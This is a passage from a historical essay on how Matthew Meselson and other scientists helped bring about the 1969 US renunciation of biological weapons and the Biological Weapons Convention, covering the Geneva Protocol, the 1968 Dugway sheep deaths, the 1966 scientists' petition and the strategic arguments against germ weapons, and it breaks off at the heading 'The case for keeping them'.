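# Biologists in arms control: the 1969 US renunciation of biological weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention

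## What were biological weapons in 1969, and what did the law forbid?

Biological weapons are microorganisms, or devices carrying them, that a state or group uses to cause disease in people, animals or crops. The United States worked on them from 1942 until 25 November 1969, when President Richard Nixon renounced them. In February 1970 he also renounced toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Governments then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first international treaty to outlaw a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. It bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring biological and toxin weapons, but it has no inspectors.

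Biologists played a part in this. Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard University, and several colleagues spent years trying to persuade officials in Washington that germ weapons did the country more harm than good. How much difference they made is hard to establish. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran a large secret programme in breach of it, so the history also bears on what a ban is worth when nobody can check compliance.

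### Germs, poisons and "CBW"

*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a top secret paper by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group for the White House, describes how biological and chemical weapons differed. A biological agent has to incubate before anyone falls ill, so it is of little use to a commander who needs a result the same day. A small amount could still infect people across hundreds of square miles, and with some agents the disease could spread beyond those who first caught it. Most chemical agents act quickly and suit a battlefield better, but an army needs far more of them.

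Toxins fall between chemical and biological weapons. Like a nerve gas, a toxin is a lifeless poison that cannot multiply in its victim or pass from one person to the next, but it comes from a living organism. In a 1977 staff history of its programme, later released with deletions (U.S. Army, 2009), the Army counted toxins as biological warfare. Others considered them chemical weapons, and Nixon's officials had to settle the matter separately in the winter of 1969–70.

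Officials also sorted agents by intended effect. Lethal agents were meant to kill, while incapacitating agents were meant to make people ill for a time without lasting injury. Riot control agents (in practice, tear gas) and herbicides were separate categories. The scheme's weakness was that an agent's actual effect could differ from the intended one. Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, pointed out that a germ chosen to disable might kill a very large number of people, or might disable too few to matter, and that making either kind required essentially the same production plant.

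Despite these differences, nearly everyone in the 1960s spoke of a single thing, "chemical and biological warfare" or CBW, for practical reasons. The same branch of the Army had run both programmes since the Second World War and tested both kinds of weapon at the same site. The one relevant treaty covered both gas and germs. A policy directive in force from 1959 to 1963 referred to being ready to use "chemical and biological weapons", without distinguishing between them. In November 1963 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which the United States had founded in 1961 to develop and negotiate arms control, began work on what Fisher, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, called "CB weapons", while the State and Defense Departments studied their own parts of the subject. Many delegations at the disarmament talks in Geneva also opposed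 splitting the two, because they feared that a separate deal on germs would leave gas weapons unaddressed.

The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* includes minutes of a staff meeting in the summer of 1969 at which Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, wanted to drop the term "CBW" because it lumped together two separate programmes. The first item of the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the order that carried out Nixon's decision, ended official use of the term, as Laird had wanted. While the two programmes shared a name, anyone defending the chemical stockpile had to defend biological weapons as well, and a president would have found it hard to give up one without the other.

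### The American programme

The US programme began as a precaution. In the autumn of 1941 Henry Stimson, then secretary of war, asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess the danger. Its committee concluded in February 1942 that biological warfare was feasible. Stimson told President Roosevelt that the work was "dirty business" but that the country must be prepared. He also made an argument that has recurred ever since, that nobody can prepare a proper defence without studying the means of attack. A civilian agency under George Merck, the head of a drug company, started the research, and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service soon took over most of it. At its wartime peak the service's biological division had 3,900 people. It built a production plant in Indiana, but the war ended before the plant had made any infectious agent. The public did not learn of the programme until a press release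 in January 1946.

By the 1960s the work was done at three main sites. Fort Detrick in Maryland did the research. Dugway Proving Ground, in the desert of western Utah, held open-air tests of both chemical and biological agents. Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, where the government built a plant in 1953, made the agents and stored the filled weapons. The scholar Jonathan Tucker listed the Army's agents in *Biological warfare*, a 2000 review in Issues in Science and Technology. The Army had two lethal bacteria, which cause anthrax and tularemia, and three incapacitating agents, which cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. It also had two toxins: botulinum, which kills, and a staphylococcal toxin meant only to disable. None of the diseases spread from person to person, though Nixon later justified the renunciation partly by the risk of global epidemics.

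The biological programme was small by Pentagon standards. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group put its yearly cost at $36.4 million, most of it for research, against $172 million proposed for the chemical programme. The chemical stockpile held about 30,000 tons of agent. The Group reported no large inventory of dried biological agent and only small quantities in special devices. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes an inventory from July 1970 that lists 220 pounds of anthrax. Much of whatever value the programme had lay in the Pine Bluff plant. The Group thought that without the plant the country would need two or three years to produce militarily significant amounts.

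The official purpose of the US biological weapons programme was deterrence in kind, which means preventing an attack by threatening to answer with the same type of weapon. In 1943 Roosevelt had said that the United States would not use poison gas unless an enemy did so first, and the wartime government treated germs in the same way. In a 1966 letter to the secretary of state, the Defense Department restated the idea that a credible ability to use such weapons could deter others from using theirs. But the letter left room for the United States to use incapacitating agents first. The president did not expect to authorise lethal agents before another nation used them, but might authorise incapacitating ones "in certain situations of national urgency". An incapacitating germ is a poor deterrent, and the military case for it in 1969 (preparing the way for a landing, for example) involved using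 it first. The Group admitted that no document set out a comprehensive national policy.

It was also unclear what there was to deter. American intelligence on Soviet chemical weapons was extensive, if incomplete, but intelligence on biological weapons was, in the Group's words, "much less firm". Analysts agreed that the Soviet Union had the means to develop an offensive capability and had shown interest in various agents, but they could not say much more.

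### The Geneva Protocol

The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925 at a conference on the arms trade, was the one treaty that dealt specifically with using biological weapons in war. The United States had proposed the ban on gas, and Poland suggested extending it to "bacteriological methods of warfare". Zanders (2026) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol belongs to the laws of war and places no limit on acquiring or stockpiling weapons. Governments that joined gave up using gas and germs but could still develop, make and store them.

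Even the ban on use was roughly a promise among the parties not to use the weapons first. They accepted their duties only "as between themselves". Zanders concludes from this phrase that if one side in a war breaks the Protocol, the other may retaliate with the same weapons, and that a party has no obligation under it towards an enemy that never joined, a colony or an insurgent force. Many governments stated these limits when they ratified, and by 1969 thirty-nine had attached reservations or declarations, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union.

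States kept the promise better than its wording might suggest. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany assured one another that they would abide by it, and gas was not used on the battlefields of Europe. Meselson gave some of the credit to the Protocol, for setting a clear standard, and some to the threat of retaliation, public abhorrence and soldiers' doubts about whether the weapons were useful. It is difficult to say how much the treaty did alone. Elsewhere, Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group was wrong to add that, as far as anyone knew, no one had used biological agents in modern times. Japanese aircraft had spread plague in Chinese towns in 1940, as Tucker recounts in Issues in Science and Technology, and after the war American intelligence officers had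 given the head of the Japanese programme immunity from prosecution in exchange for its data.

The United States proposed the Protocol but had still not ratified it by 1969. The Coolidge administration sent it to the Senate in 1926 and did almost nothing to build support. It seems to have expected easy approval, since senators had approved a similar ban four years earlier without a dissenting vote. The Army's Chemical Warfare Service, the American Legion, parts of the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society campaigned against the treaty, arguing that nations would ignore it in wartime and that gas was more humane than bombs and bullets. The first organised scientists to have a real effect on American policy towards the Protocol were therefore chemists who opposed it. The Senate debated the treaty but never voted on it, and President Truman withdrew it in 1947.

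By 1969 the Protocol had 84 parties, including every member of the Warsaw Pact, Communist China and all of NATO except the United States. When Secretary of State William Rogers asked for the Protocol to go back to the Senate, the State Department (1970) called the United States the only major military power outside it. The US legal position was inconsistent. The United States had voted at the United Nations in 1966 and 1968 for strict observance of the Protocol's principles, while the Army told officers in a manual that the Protocol was not binding on the country. The Defense Department also disagreed with State Department lawyers, who held that the Protocol's basic rule had become customary international law, which binds every state whether or not it has signed.

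The Protocol clearly did not forbid any country to own biological weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group noted that ratifying it would not restrict American research, production or stockpiling in any way. Eliminating the weapons would require a new treaty, or a government willing to give them up by itself.

### Sheep, ships and tear gas

For most of the 1960s, few Americans outside the government gave these weapons much thought. That changed after the Army tested VX, a nerve agent, from an aircraft at Dugway, Utah, on 13 March 1968. The next day, sheep began to die in and around Skull Valley, some 30 miles away, and about 6,400 died within a week. Army spokesmen denied having run any recent hazardous tests. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) reports that on 21 March Senator Frank Moss of Utah made public a Pentagon document confirming the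 test. Axios' *Flashback* (2024) adds that the Pentagon had released the document by mistake, and that ranchers said the false denials had deprived them of the chance to treat their animals.

The Army never accepted responsibility, though in 1970 its own researchers found VX in snow and grass from the area and described the evidence as "incontrovertible". Their report was confidential until 1978 and went unnoticed for another two decades, until Woolf (1998) brought it to light in *Army*, a story for the Salt Lake Tribune. Ison (1995), in *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway*, reports that the government paid more than $1 million for compensation and investigations, and judges that Dugway still could not restore its reputation as a safe site.

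Two more embarrassments followed in 1969. The Army had been disposing of old chemical munitions by loading them into surplus ships and sinking them, and that spring the public learned that it planned to send about 27,000 tons more across the country by rail for dumping in the Atlantic. Members of Congress whose districts lay along the route objected. Then, in July, nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, the Japanese island that the United States still governed, and sickened more than twenty people, nearly all American soldiers. The leak exposed a stockpile that neither Okinawans nor most Americans had known about, and the US government promised to remove it.

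Unlike these accidents, the use of chemicals in Vietnam was deliberate. American forces had been using CS, a strong tear gas, since 1965, and they sprayed herbicides to strip cover from roadsides and destroy crops. Commanders defended CS as a humane alternative to high explosive, especially where enemy soldiers were mixed in with civilians. Meselson thought such cases were uncommon. By his account, most of the roughly 7,000 tons used by 1969 had supported ordinary combat, for instance by driving soldiers out of shelter and into gunfire. All the armies of the First World War released about 13,000 tons of tear and other harassing gases. No rule required a president to approve any of the use in Vietnam, according to the State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* from October 1969.

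The use of tear gas in Vietnam also renewed debate over the Protocol, which bans "other gases" as well as poisonous ones. Many governments read those words to include tear gas. On 7 April 1969 the New York Times argued in an editorial, excerpted in the chronology CBW Events, that American practice violated the spirit of the Protocol if not its letter, and urged Congress to take down the "Please Do Not Disturb" sign from the programme. Congress then passed a law, dated 19 November 1969, that restricted the transport and open-air testing of chemical and biological agents. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) lists this law.

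Almost all of this concerned chemicals, including VX, CS, the herbicides, the munitions dumped in the Atlantic and the agent that leaked on Okinawa. The biological programme had a smaller scare in May 1969, when scientists found antibodies to Venezuelan equine encephalitis, one of the diseases in the arsenal, in animals around Dugway. There was also the old Communist charge that the United States had waged germ warfare in Korea, which Soviet documents now suggest was a fabrication. But the public used the term "CBW" for both kinds of weapon and did not distinguish carefully between them, so the anger over gas fell on both programmes. Giving up the biological programme would be a much smaller loss than giving up the chemical one.

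Laird, the defence secretary, expected more criticism, and on 30 April 1969 he urged an immediate study by the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, whose staff Henry Kissinger led. That summer the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a panel of outside scientists that advised presidents until 1973, also examined the biological weapons programme.

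## How did biologists come to advise on arms control?

When Laird asked for the study in April 1969, Matthew Meselson had been raising the subject of biological weapons in Washington for nearly six years. He was a biologist, not an official or a strategist, and was known in his field for an experiment, published with Frank Stahl in 1958, that showed how DNA copies itself. The fullest accounts of how he moved into weapons policy are interviews he gave decades later. His memory is sometimes wrong, but letters and government papers from the time, many now in an archive at Harvard, support most of his account.

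### A summer job

At 94, Meselson told the interviewer in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he got into the subject "purely by accident". In 1963 his friend Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, sat on the committee that advised ACDA. The agency was new, had money, and was still working out what to do, so it hired six academics for the summer. Doty nominated Meselson, whose laboratory was running well without him. Calling it an accident may be a little modest, since as a graduate student in 1954 he had neglected his laboratory work to organise scientists against atmospheric nuclear tests, according to Jaffe in *Pauling, Meselson, and Socrates*.

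ACDA first asked Meselson to work on arms control for nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject, and after briefings from some very senior people he decided he would never have anything useful to add. He told his superior, the Cornell chemist Franklin Long, that he was a chemist and biologist and would do better working on chemical and biological weapons. Long agreed. The man who had covered those weapons before him had killed himself, and Meselson inherited his papers. In Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), Meselson adds that he soon dropped chemical weapons because covering both was too much for one summer.

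Meselson went to the CIA to ask what other countries were doing, and learned that the agency knew very little. Then he went to Fort Detrick, where his guide was Leroy Fothergill, an immunologist who had taught at Harvard Medical School. They came to a seven-storey building with fake windows, and Fothergill explained that the Army made anthrax there. When Meselson asked why, Fothergill answered that biological weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason for the United States not to develop them, because poorer countries could then afford them too.

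Meselson's account of the conversation at Fort Detrick is from memory, but he was making the argument by 1963. In a letter of 14 October that year to Robert Kastenmeier, a congressman from Wisconsin, he wrote that "radically cheap" weapons would work almost wholly to the disadvantage of large powers (Meselson 1963).

His account of what happened next inside the government needs more correction. He remembers a "slumbering topic" that nobody senior cared about until West Germany asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored on its territory, a request that went straight to the Committee of Principals, the cabinet-level officials who dealt with arms control. There was a German question, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1963), a memorandum dated 29 October, describes a proposal to supply West Germany with chemical munitions for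 a NATO retaliatory force, not to let it use weapons already there. In the memorandum, the agency's director, William Foster, asked the Principals to put off any decision until the government had reappraised both chemical and biological weapons.

Officials were already paying some attention to the topic. The secretary of state had asked ACDA whether a ban on biological weapons could be combined with an international programme in biology and medicine, and Foster had reported back on 11 September. Meselson recalls that Foster tried to pass the subject to McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security assistant, and that Bundy passed it back. This fits Fisher's account, which traced the agency's studies to a request from Bundy's office. The papers Meselson wrote that summer may have helped, but officials had their own reasons to be interested.

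### Clearances, lunches and committee rooms

Congress distrusted people who worked on arms control, so everyone at ACDA needed a very high security clearance. This unintentionally left colleagues free to talk about anything. Meselson compared the place to a college. His office mate was the physicist Freeman Dyson, who encouraged him to keep going. Meselson's connection with ACDA lasted beyond the summer. In April 1964 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little (1964) wrote to him as an ACDA consultant on chemical and biological warfare. His work at ACDA gave him an advantage over most critics of the programme, who had to argue about secret work they could not see.

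Meselson's position at Harvard also helped. Kennedy had brought many Harvard people to Washington, and many of them stayed on under Johnson. Bundy, one of them, had hired Meselson while he was a dean at Harvard. When Meselson made his case to him, Bundy promised that biological weapons would stay out of the war plans, but their development continued.

Meselson met Henry Kissinger over lunch, as they worked in adjacent buildings and ate in the same kitchen. From 1966 they also attended a monthly arms control seminar for people from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Meselson credits Kissinger with creating the seminar, but Kissinger was probably not running it alone. The Meselson CBW Archive's *1966*, a dated list of letters, includes a January letter about the seminar from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling to the Pentagon's head of research.

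The two also travelled together to a Pugwash meeting in Europe. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Canadian village of that name, let scientists from both sides of the Cold War discuss disarmament in private. A Pugwash working paper on biological warfare was circulating by May 1964, and much of Meselson's correspondence in 1966 concerned whether outsiders could detect field tests of biological weapons. Scientists in this network also shared news. On 31 October 1969 the Swedish microbiologist Carl-Göran Hedén, who was active in Pugwash, wrote to the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the United States was very nearly ready to give up its entire biological weapons effort. Meselson kept a copy of the letter in his file of correspondence with Doty. Less than four weeks after it was written, Nixon announced that the United States would give up the effort.

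After Nixon's election, Meselson ran into Kissinger, the newly named national security adviser, at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. He also gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a lethal organism from space, which Kissinger supposedly passed on to the president. Meselson had only Kissinger's word that Nixon read the book, or cared. The Meselson CBW Archive's *1969* lists Kissinger's thank-you letter, dated 23 June, months after the airport meeting.

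The list also shows that Meselson declined a post in the new administration on 20 January, the day Nixon took office. He advised from outside instead. His friendship with Kissinger gave him access, but he also had help from Han Swyter, a former Pentagon systems analyst, and dealt with Michael Guhin of the NSC staff. By July he was planning what Swyter called "the paper for Henry". Swyter (1969) urged him to focus it on the Geneva Protocol, and two days later Guhin wrote to him about a proposed paper on the Protocol.

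Meselson also worked through Congress. He assumed that few members would want to see him, so he started with the young assistants who drafted their speeches and were always looking for material. He had done this from the beginning. When he wrote to Kastenmeier in 1963, a legislative assistant, Mirel (1963), replied, offering him time and a look at the office files. Mirel had already sent copies of much of the material to Victor Sidel, a Boston doctor from Physicians for Social Responsibility who had also asked for it. In one week of November 1969, eight senators wrote to Meselson about a conference on chemical and biological warfare.

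The most important of them was William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and had asked Meselson to brief it in closed session. Meselson recalls that the request arose from a debate over missile defence, which Fulbright thought pointless if the Soviet Union could attack with germs anyway. The debate in 1969 was over Nixon's plan to build an anti-missile system, though Meselson remembers it as being over a treaty proposed by Reagan, who only became president in 1981. Doty gave a different reason for the hearings when he telephoned Britain on 15 May 1969. According to a British note of the call, also in Meselson's file, some feared that American nuclear deterrence was weakening and wondered whether chemical and biological weapons might make up for it. Doty said that Meselson had turned the debate around, and that the Senate might now act on the Geneva Protocol for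 the first time in years. Doty had reason to promote Meselson, as he was a close friend and was arranging for him to meet the British government's chief scientific adviser. Still, the editor of the Annals of Internal Medicine (1969) also wrote of the "major part" Meselson had taken in the hearing.

He later told Statecraft that he had always preferred to keep quiet about biological weapons, for fear of giving people ideas, but other evidence contradicts this. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had got a list of some thirty science journalists from an editor at the Washington Post and worked through it, which led to articles all over the country. He also published on the subject himself and helped organise a petition with its own press conference.

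### Five thousand signatures

The petition grew out of anger over Vietnam. In January 1966, 29 scientists from the Boston area sent senior officials a statement condemning the use of chemicals there as immoral and against the national interest, as The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Scientists Attack Use of Chemical* reported. That summer Meselson and John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, prepared the larger petition. Meselson (1966) set out the plan in a letter to Doty on 30 August. Doty would first send a copy to Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, which would give the White House advance notice. The organisers would then collect signatures through the Federation of American Scientists, tell the press, and deliver the petition after several weeks.

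The text warned Johnson against weakening the restraints on chemical and biological weapons, which could become far cheaper than nuclear ones and put mass destruction within reach of more countries. It had three requests:

- a White House study of policy on these weapons, including possible arms control measures
- an end to the use of anti-personnel and anti-crop chemicals in Vietnam
- a categorical declaration that the United States would not use chemical or biological weapons first.

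Twenty-two scientists signed the letter first, among them Doty, Dyson and several Nobel laureates. A newspaper editorial preserved in the petition file welcomed the idea of a study but called it a tactical error to announce some of the findings in the same document. *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (Kramer, 1966) reported that the organisers had more than 5,000 names by late December. According to Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*, four scientists, three of them from Harvard, delivered the letter on 14 February 1967. The signers included 17 Nobel laureates, seven of them physicists, and 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences (127 by Hornig's count). A covering letter, prompted by the recent American vote at the United Nations, also asked that the United States join the Geneva Protocol.

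Hornig already agreed with the petitioners on the main point. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Hornig)*, from December 1966, he had told Johnson that PSAC, after several years of review, wanted a public promise not to use biological weapons first. He added that a low-key statement before the petition arrived would let the White House handle the petition with the least fuss. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, agreed with the wording but did not want to push it through over the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

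After meeting the scientists, Hornig told Johnson that they had thought hard about the problem and were not simply using it to attack the war. He proposed the statement again, now covering chemical weapons too but exempting tear gas and herbicides. Johnson marked neither of the options Hornig gave him. The difficulty, according to another White House memorandum in Meselson's petition file, was that the Chiefs wanted to keep the option of first use until they knew more about how well incapacitating agents worked. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Petition to President Johnson* lists memoranda on the subject up to 25 February. The petitioners did not get their declaration, and the spraying in Vietnam continued.

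So the petition failed to bring about the White House study it called for, which had to wait for another president. It did give Hornig a second chance to make PSAC's case, and it showed that concern reached well beyond a few people at Harvard. The petition stated that "no lasting distinction" between chemical and biological warfare was feasible, but Nixon's officials later drew that distinction.

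### The others

Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, said that Meselson, "more than any other person in the world", was responsible for the BWC, as quoted in Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018). Meselson thought that no one person could have done it.

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, disagreed with the petition's all-or-nothing approach. By 1967 he was a leading advocate of treating biological weapons separately from chemical ones, as a first step towards a political solution. Ivan Bennett, a physician, chaired the PSAC panel that examined these weapons in 1969, and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, was a member of PSAC. Meselson, one of the outside critics, had been writing to the staff of PSAC since 1964. In May 1969 he wrote to Bennett about riot control agents, and in November Garwin wrote to him about a Pugwash report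 on the same subject.

Lawyers and military men belonged to the network too. George Bunn, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, exchanged letters with Meselson about the Geneva Protocol throughout 1969, and Frederic Brown, an Army officer, had written a history of restraint in chemical warfare. The network also included Julian Robinson in Britain, whom Meselson considered the best scholar in the field. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *September 1969*, which describes Meselson's file of letters from that month, lists Bennett, Bunn, Swyter, Robinson and Kissinger among his correspondents.

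### Biologists on the other side

Few of these people were microbiologists, and the microbiologists who knew most about biological weapons had generally helped to make them. Vogel's history *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (2021) shows that leading members of the profession organised the wartime research and staffed Fort Detrick. Many kept up the connection afterwards out of patriotism or for the money, even though secrecy limited what they could publish. Vogel argues that these advisers also helped to contain dissent in their own field.

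One of them, the Columbia University microbiologist Theodor Rosebury, was the main early dissenter. He co-wrote a 1942 report that the programme's founders read, and by 1948 he was giving public lectures on germ warfare and peace. Meselson (1986) could recall no other biologist who made a sustained effort against the programme between 1944 and 1950. The two were in contact by January 1966, when Rosebury wrote to Meselson about an article for Pugwash.

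The division became public at the American Society for Microbiology. In 1955, at the request of the armed forces, the society's council had set up a committee to advise the Army's Chemical Corps. Members needed security clearance, and the society's president consulted Fort Detrick's technical director before appointing new ones. In 1967 members of the society in northern California asked the council what the committee was for. The reply, which their branch printed in the American Society for Microbiology's *President's Message* (1967), was not very reassuring, because the society's secretary could say only what the committee's purpose "apparently" was.

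Alvin Clark, the branch president, followed up by asking whether the society advised any other laboratory in this way, whether the microbiologists or the Army gained from the arrangement, and whether a committee should keep its conclusions secret from the members it represented. He called a special meeting for 11 November 1967 and invited the committee's chairman, James Moulder. Lederberg spoke too, as did J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had run the Army's research on these weapons and written a book about them. Some at the meeting doubted that a scientific society should take a moral position on biological warfare, whatever its members thought individually. The branch's officers then put a resolution to a postal vote, with ballots due by 19 January 1968, according to a notice from the American Society for Microbiology. In May 1969 the virologist Alice Huang wrote to Meselson about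 speaking at one of the society's meetings.

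## What case did biologists and strategists make against germ weapons?

Microbiologists quarreled partly over morals, but the case that reached Nixon's officials in 1969 was mostly about American interests. Biologists argued that nobody could predict what a germ weapon would do, and that it would act too slowly to help an army in a fight. Strategists argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not also need germ weapons, and that a rich country should want mass killing to stay expensive. Neither group's arguments were enough alone, because an unpredictable weapon may still be worth having if no other weapon can do the same thing, and keeping a redundant one in storage does little harm unless other countries are likely to copy it.

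### Slow, uncertain and hard to call back

In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council described biological agents as cheap but "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable". To work as a weapon, a germ has to survive in the open air, infect people and multiply in them, and the weather and the victims' health and immunity can change the result. According to meeting minutes reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), Vincent McRae of the White House science office said there was little data for judging how well the weapons would work. He thought this was true even of an attack on an island, the case the military liked to cite.

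Incubation also made retaliation slow. Lee DuBridge, a physicist and Nixon's science adviser, estimated that the disease would incubate for perhaps two weeks after an enemy attack, and that another two weeks would pass before the United States could retaliate. The enemy's people would then take time to fall ill.

Biologists also worried that the diseases would persist after a war. Several of those in the American arsenal normally live in animals: tularemia in rabbits and rodents, brucellosis and Q fever in livestock, and Venezuelan equine encephalitis in rodents and horses, with mosquitoes carrying it between them. A large attack might establish one of these diseases in the wildlife of a region that had never had it, and it could infect people for years. Antibodies found in animals around Dugway in 1969 made this risk seem more real, though they did not prove that Army tests were the source.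 Anthrax spores can also persist in soil. Gruinard, a Scottish island where Britain tested anthrax during the Second World War, was still closed to the public in 1969.

The biologists' most speculative point was about mutation. A microbe can change as it multiplies through many hosts, so the strain that became established in the wild might differ from the one the Army had tested. Nobody could predict whether it would be more dangerous or milder.

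The argument about human epidemics was weaker than it sounded. DuBridge told the president that scientists did not know how the agents would spread or whether they would cause epidemics. Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the talk of global plagues a red herring, since the American agents were not contagious. The risk of creating a lasting reservoir of disease in animals was a better objection to the weapons the United States actually had. The officials who ran the review also qualified the claim that nobody could control the weapons, noting in a footnote to their options paper that tests suggested the agents were controllable in uses short of a strategic attack if the user allowed large safety zones.

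### Estimates from the United Nations and the WHO

While the US government was reviewing its policy, two international groups tried to estimate what a large attack would do. UN Secretary-General U Thant appointed fourteen experts from different countries, who reported in July 1969. Meselson played a small part in the preparations by sending the UN's disarmament staff a list of competent microbiologists and epidemiologists that January.

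The UN experts compared what a single strategic bomber could do with each kind of weapon. A one-megaton nuclear bomb might affect up to 300 square kilometres and nerve gas up to 60. Biological agents might affect as many as 100,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Iceland. Half the people there might fall ill, and a quarter might die if they had no medical care. The experts warned that nobody could foresee how long the effects of large-scale use would last. According to Wright, in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, U Thant added a strongly worded foreword appealing to all nations to accept the Geneva Protocol and eliminate the weapons from their arsenals.

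The full report by the World Health Organization's (WHO) own consultants came out in 1970. Their best-known estimate was that one aircraft releasing anthrax near a large city could kill about 100,000 people and make even more ill. They too stressed that such figures were uncertain, since the outcome would depend on the weather, the state of the population and many other factors.

Both sets of numbers come from calculations about hypothetical attacks that go well for the attacker, so they are poor forecasts of any real attack. But they do show why biologists who called the weapons unreliable could also fear them. They also show why cost mattered so much in the argument, because an attacker able to threaten a city with one aircraft would not need a large air force or a nuclear industry.

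### Nuclear weapons already did the job

The strategists on the NSC staff thought germ weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, because the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads. In a smaller war, the weapons were nearly useless for retaliation because a response would take too long. The government would first have to recognise that an outbreak was an attack, then find the attacker, deliver its own agent and wait for it to work.

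A secret attack was a more plausible danger, but an American stockpile offered no protection against it. Laird conceded in a press statement that the origin of a biological attack would not always be clear, which made the programme's deterrent value less definite than that of chemical weapons. The NSC staff thought little could be done about a secret attack beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices.

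The staff also saw little use for incapacitating agents. They thought that even a first strike with them would help only against an unprepared enemy that could not retaliate, by which they meant a poor country. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the review and defended the agents, accepted that they would kill some people, possibly children, the elderly and those already ill. Kissinger later said that the existing incapacitants were "lethal to anyone without two nurses". McRae thought a good chemical incapacitant would be more useful than a biological one because it would act faster and more predictably, though the United States did not have one that worked well.

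In its study that summer, PSAC recommended that the US renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it, destroy the existing stocks and build no new ones. Wampler summarises a memorandum from DuBridge that reports this advice. DuBridge agreed with the recommendations.

The Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis, which compared weapons by their cost and what they added to the country's forces, made a similar argument. Wright lists it among the bodies that sent information and proposals to the review. It was part of the office of the defence secretary, which recommended keeping only defensive research. The defence secretary's staff thus reached nearly the same policy as the scientists, although the analysts started from what the forces needed rather than from what the agents would do.

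### The cheap-weapon argument

Meselson had concluded from his visit to Fort Detrick that a cheap weapon of mass killing helps poorer countries more than it helps the United States. This argument made germ weapons a liability, whereas the government could have left merely redundant weapons in storage. Wright quotes a writer who in 1964 described the interest of great powers in trying to "keep war very expensive". Han Swyter made the same case to a symposium at the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969. He argued that as chemical and biological weapons spread, the United States would lose some of the advantage of its nuclear and conventional forces, so it had a strong incentive to discourage other countries from acquiring them.

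Officials were already familiar with the idea. A policy draft from the Johnson years, published by the State Department, starts from the hypothesis that the spread of lethal chemical and biological weapons was against the national interest. The aim was to reduce the risk that American actions would encourage that spread.

There are four cases to compare, depending on what the United States does and whether others copy the weapons.

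| | Others do not acquire the weapons | Others acquire the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps them** | It has a small extra option that its nuclear weapons largely duplicate. | It can answer in kind, slowly, but many more countries can threaten its cities. |
| **United States renounces them** | It gives up the extra option and keeps its nuclear and conventional lead. | Its cities are just as exposed, and it must answer with other weapons. |

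Leaving aside money and political damage, keeping the weapons looks slightly better for the United States in either column. But the columns differ far more than the rows do. Renouncing the weapons therefore makes sense if it lowers the chance of ending up in the right-hand column enough to make up for the lost option.

Let *V* be the value to the United States of having its own biological weapons, and *L* the loss it would suffer if such weapons spread to other countries. Let *p* be the chance that they spread if it keeps its own, and *q* the chance if it gives them up. Renouncing is the better choice when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *V*. Suppose the loss from spread is fifty times the value of the weapons. Renunciation is then the better choice if it reduces the chance of spread by more than two percentage points. Redundancy matters to the argument because the less the weapons are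 worth to their owner, the less its renunciation has to influence other countries.

No one knew whether the United States had even that much influence. The NSC staff believed that virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents, but knew of none that considered them important to its security, so there was at least some restraint to preserve. Kissinger observed that attention from senior officials tends to raise a weapon's priority, and thought the low priority of biological weapons was "a form of tacit arms control". A large American programme could have undone that by leading other governments to think the weapons were worth having.

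On the other hand, the Soviet Union, or any government that feared its neighbour, might want the weapons whatever Washington did. The argument was also much stronger for the United States than for a poor country without nuclear weapons, which could see cheap mass destruction as an advantage. Such a country needed other reasons to forgo the weapons, such as the fear that its neighbours would get them too.

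Biologists also worried about the future because their field was advancing quickly. Fred Iklé, a later director of ACDA, told senators that without a ban, new developments in biology might cause concern because they could be used in weapons. On this view, a weapon that was awkward in 1969 might become practical, and it was better to stop before states began competing.

### The case for keeping them

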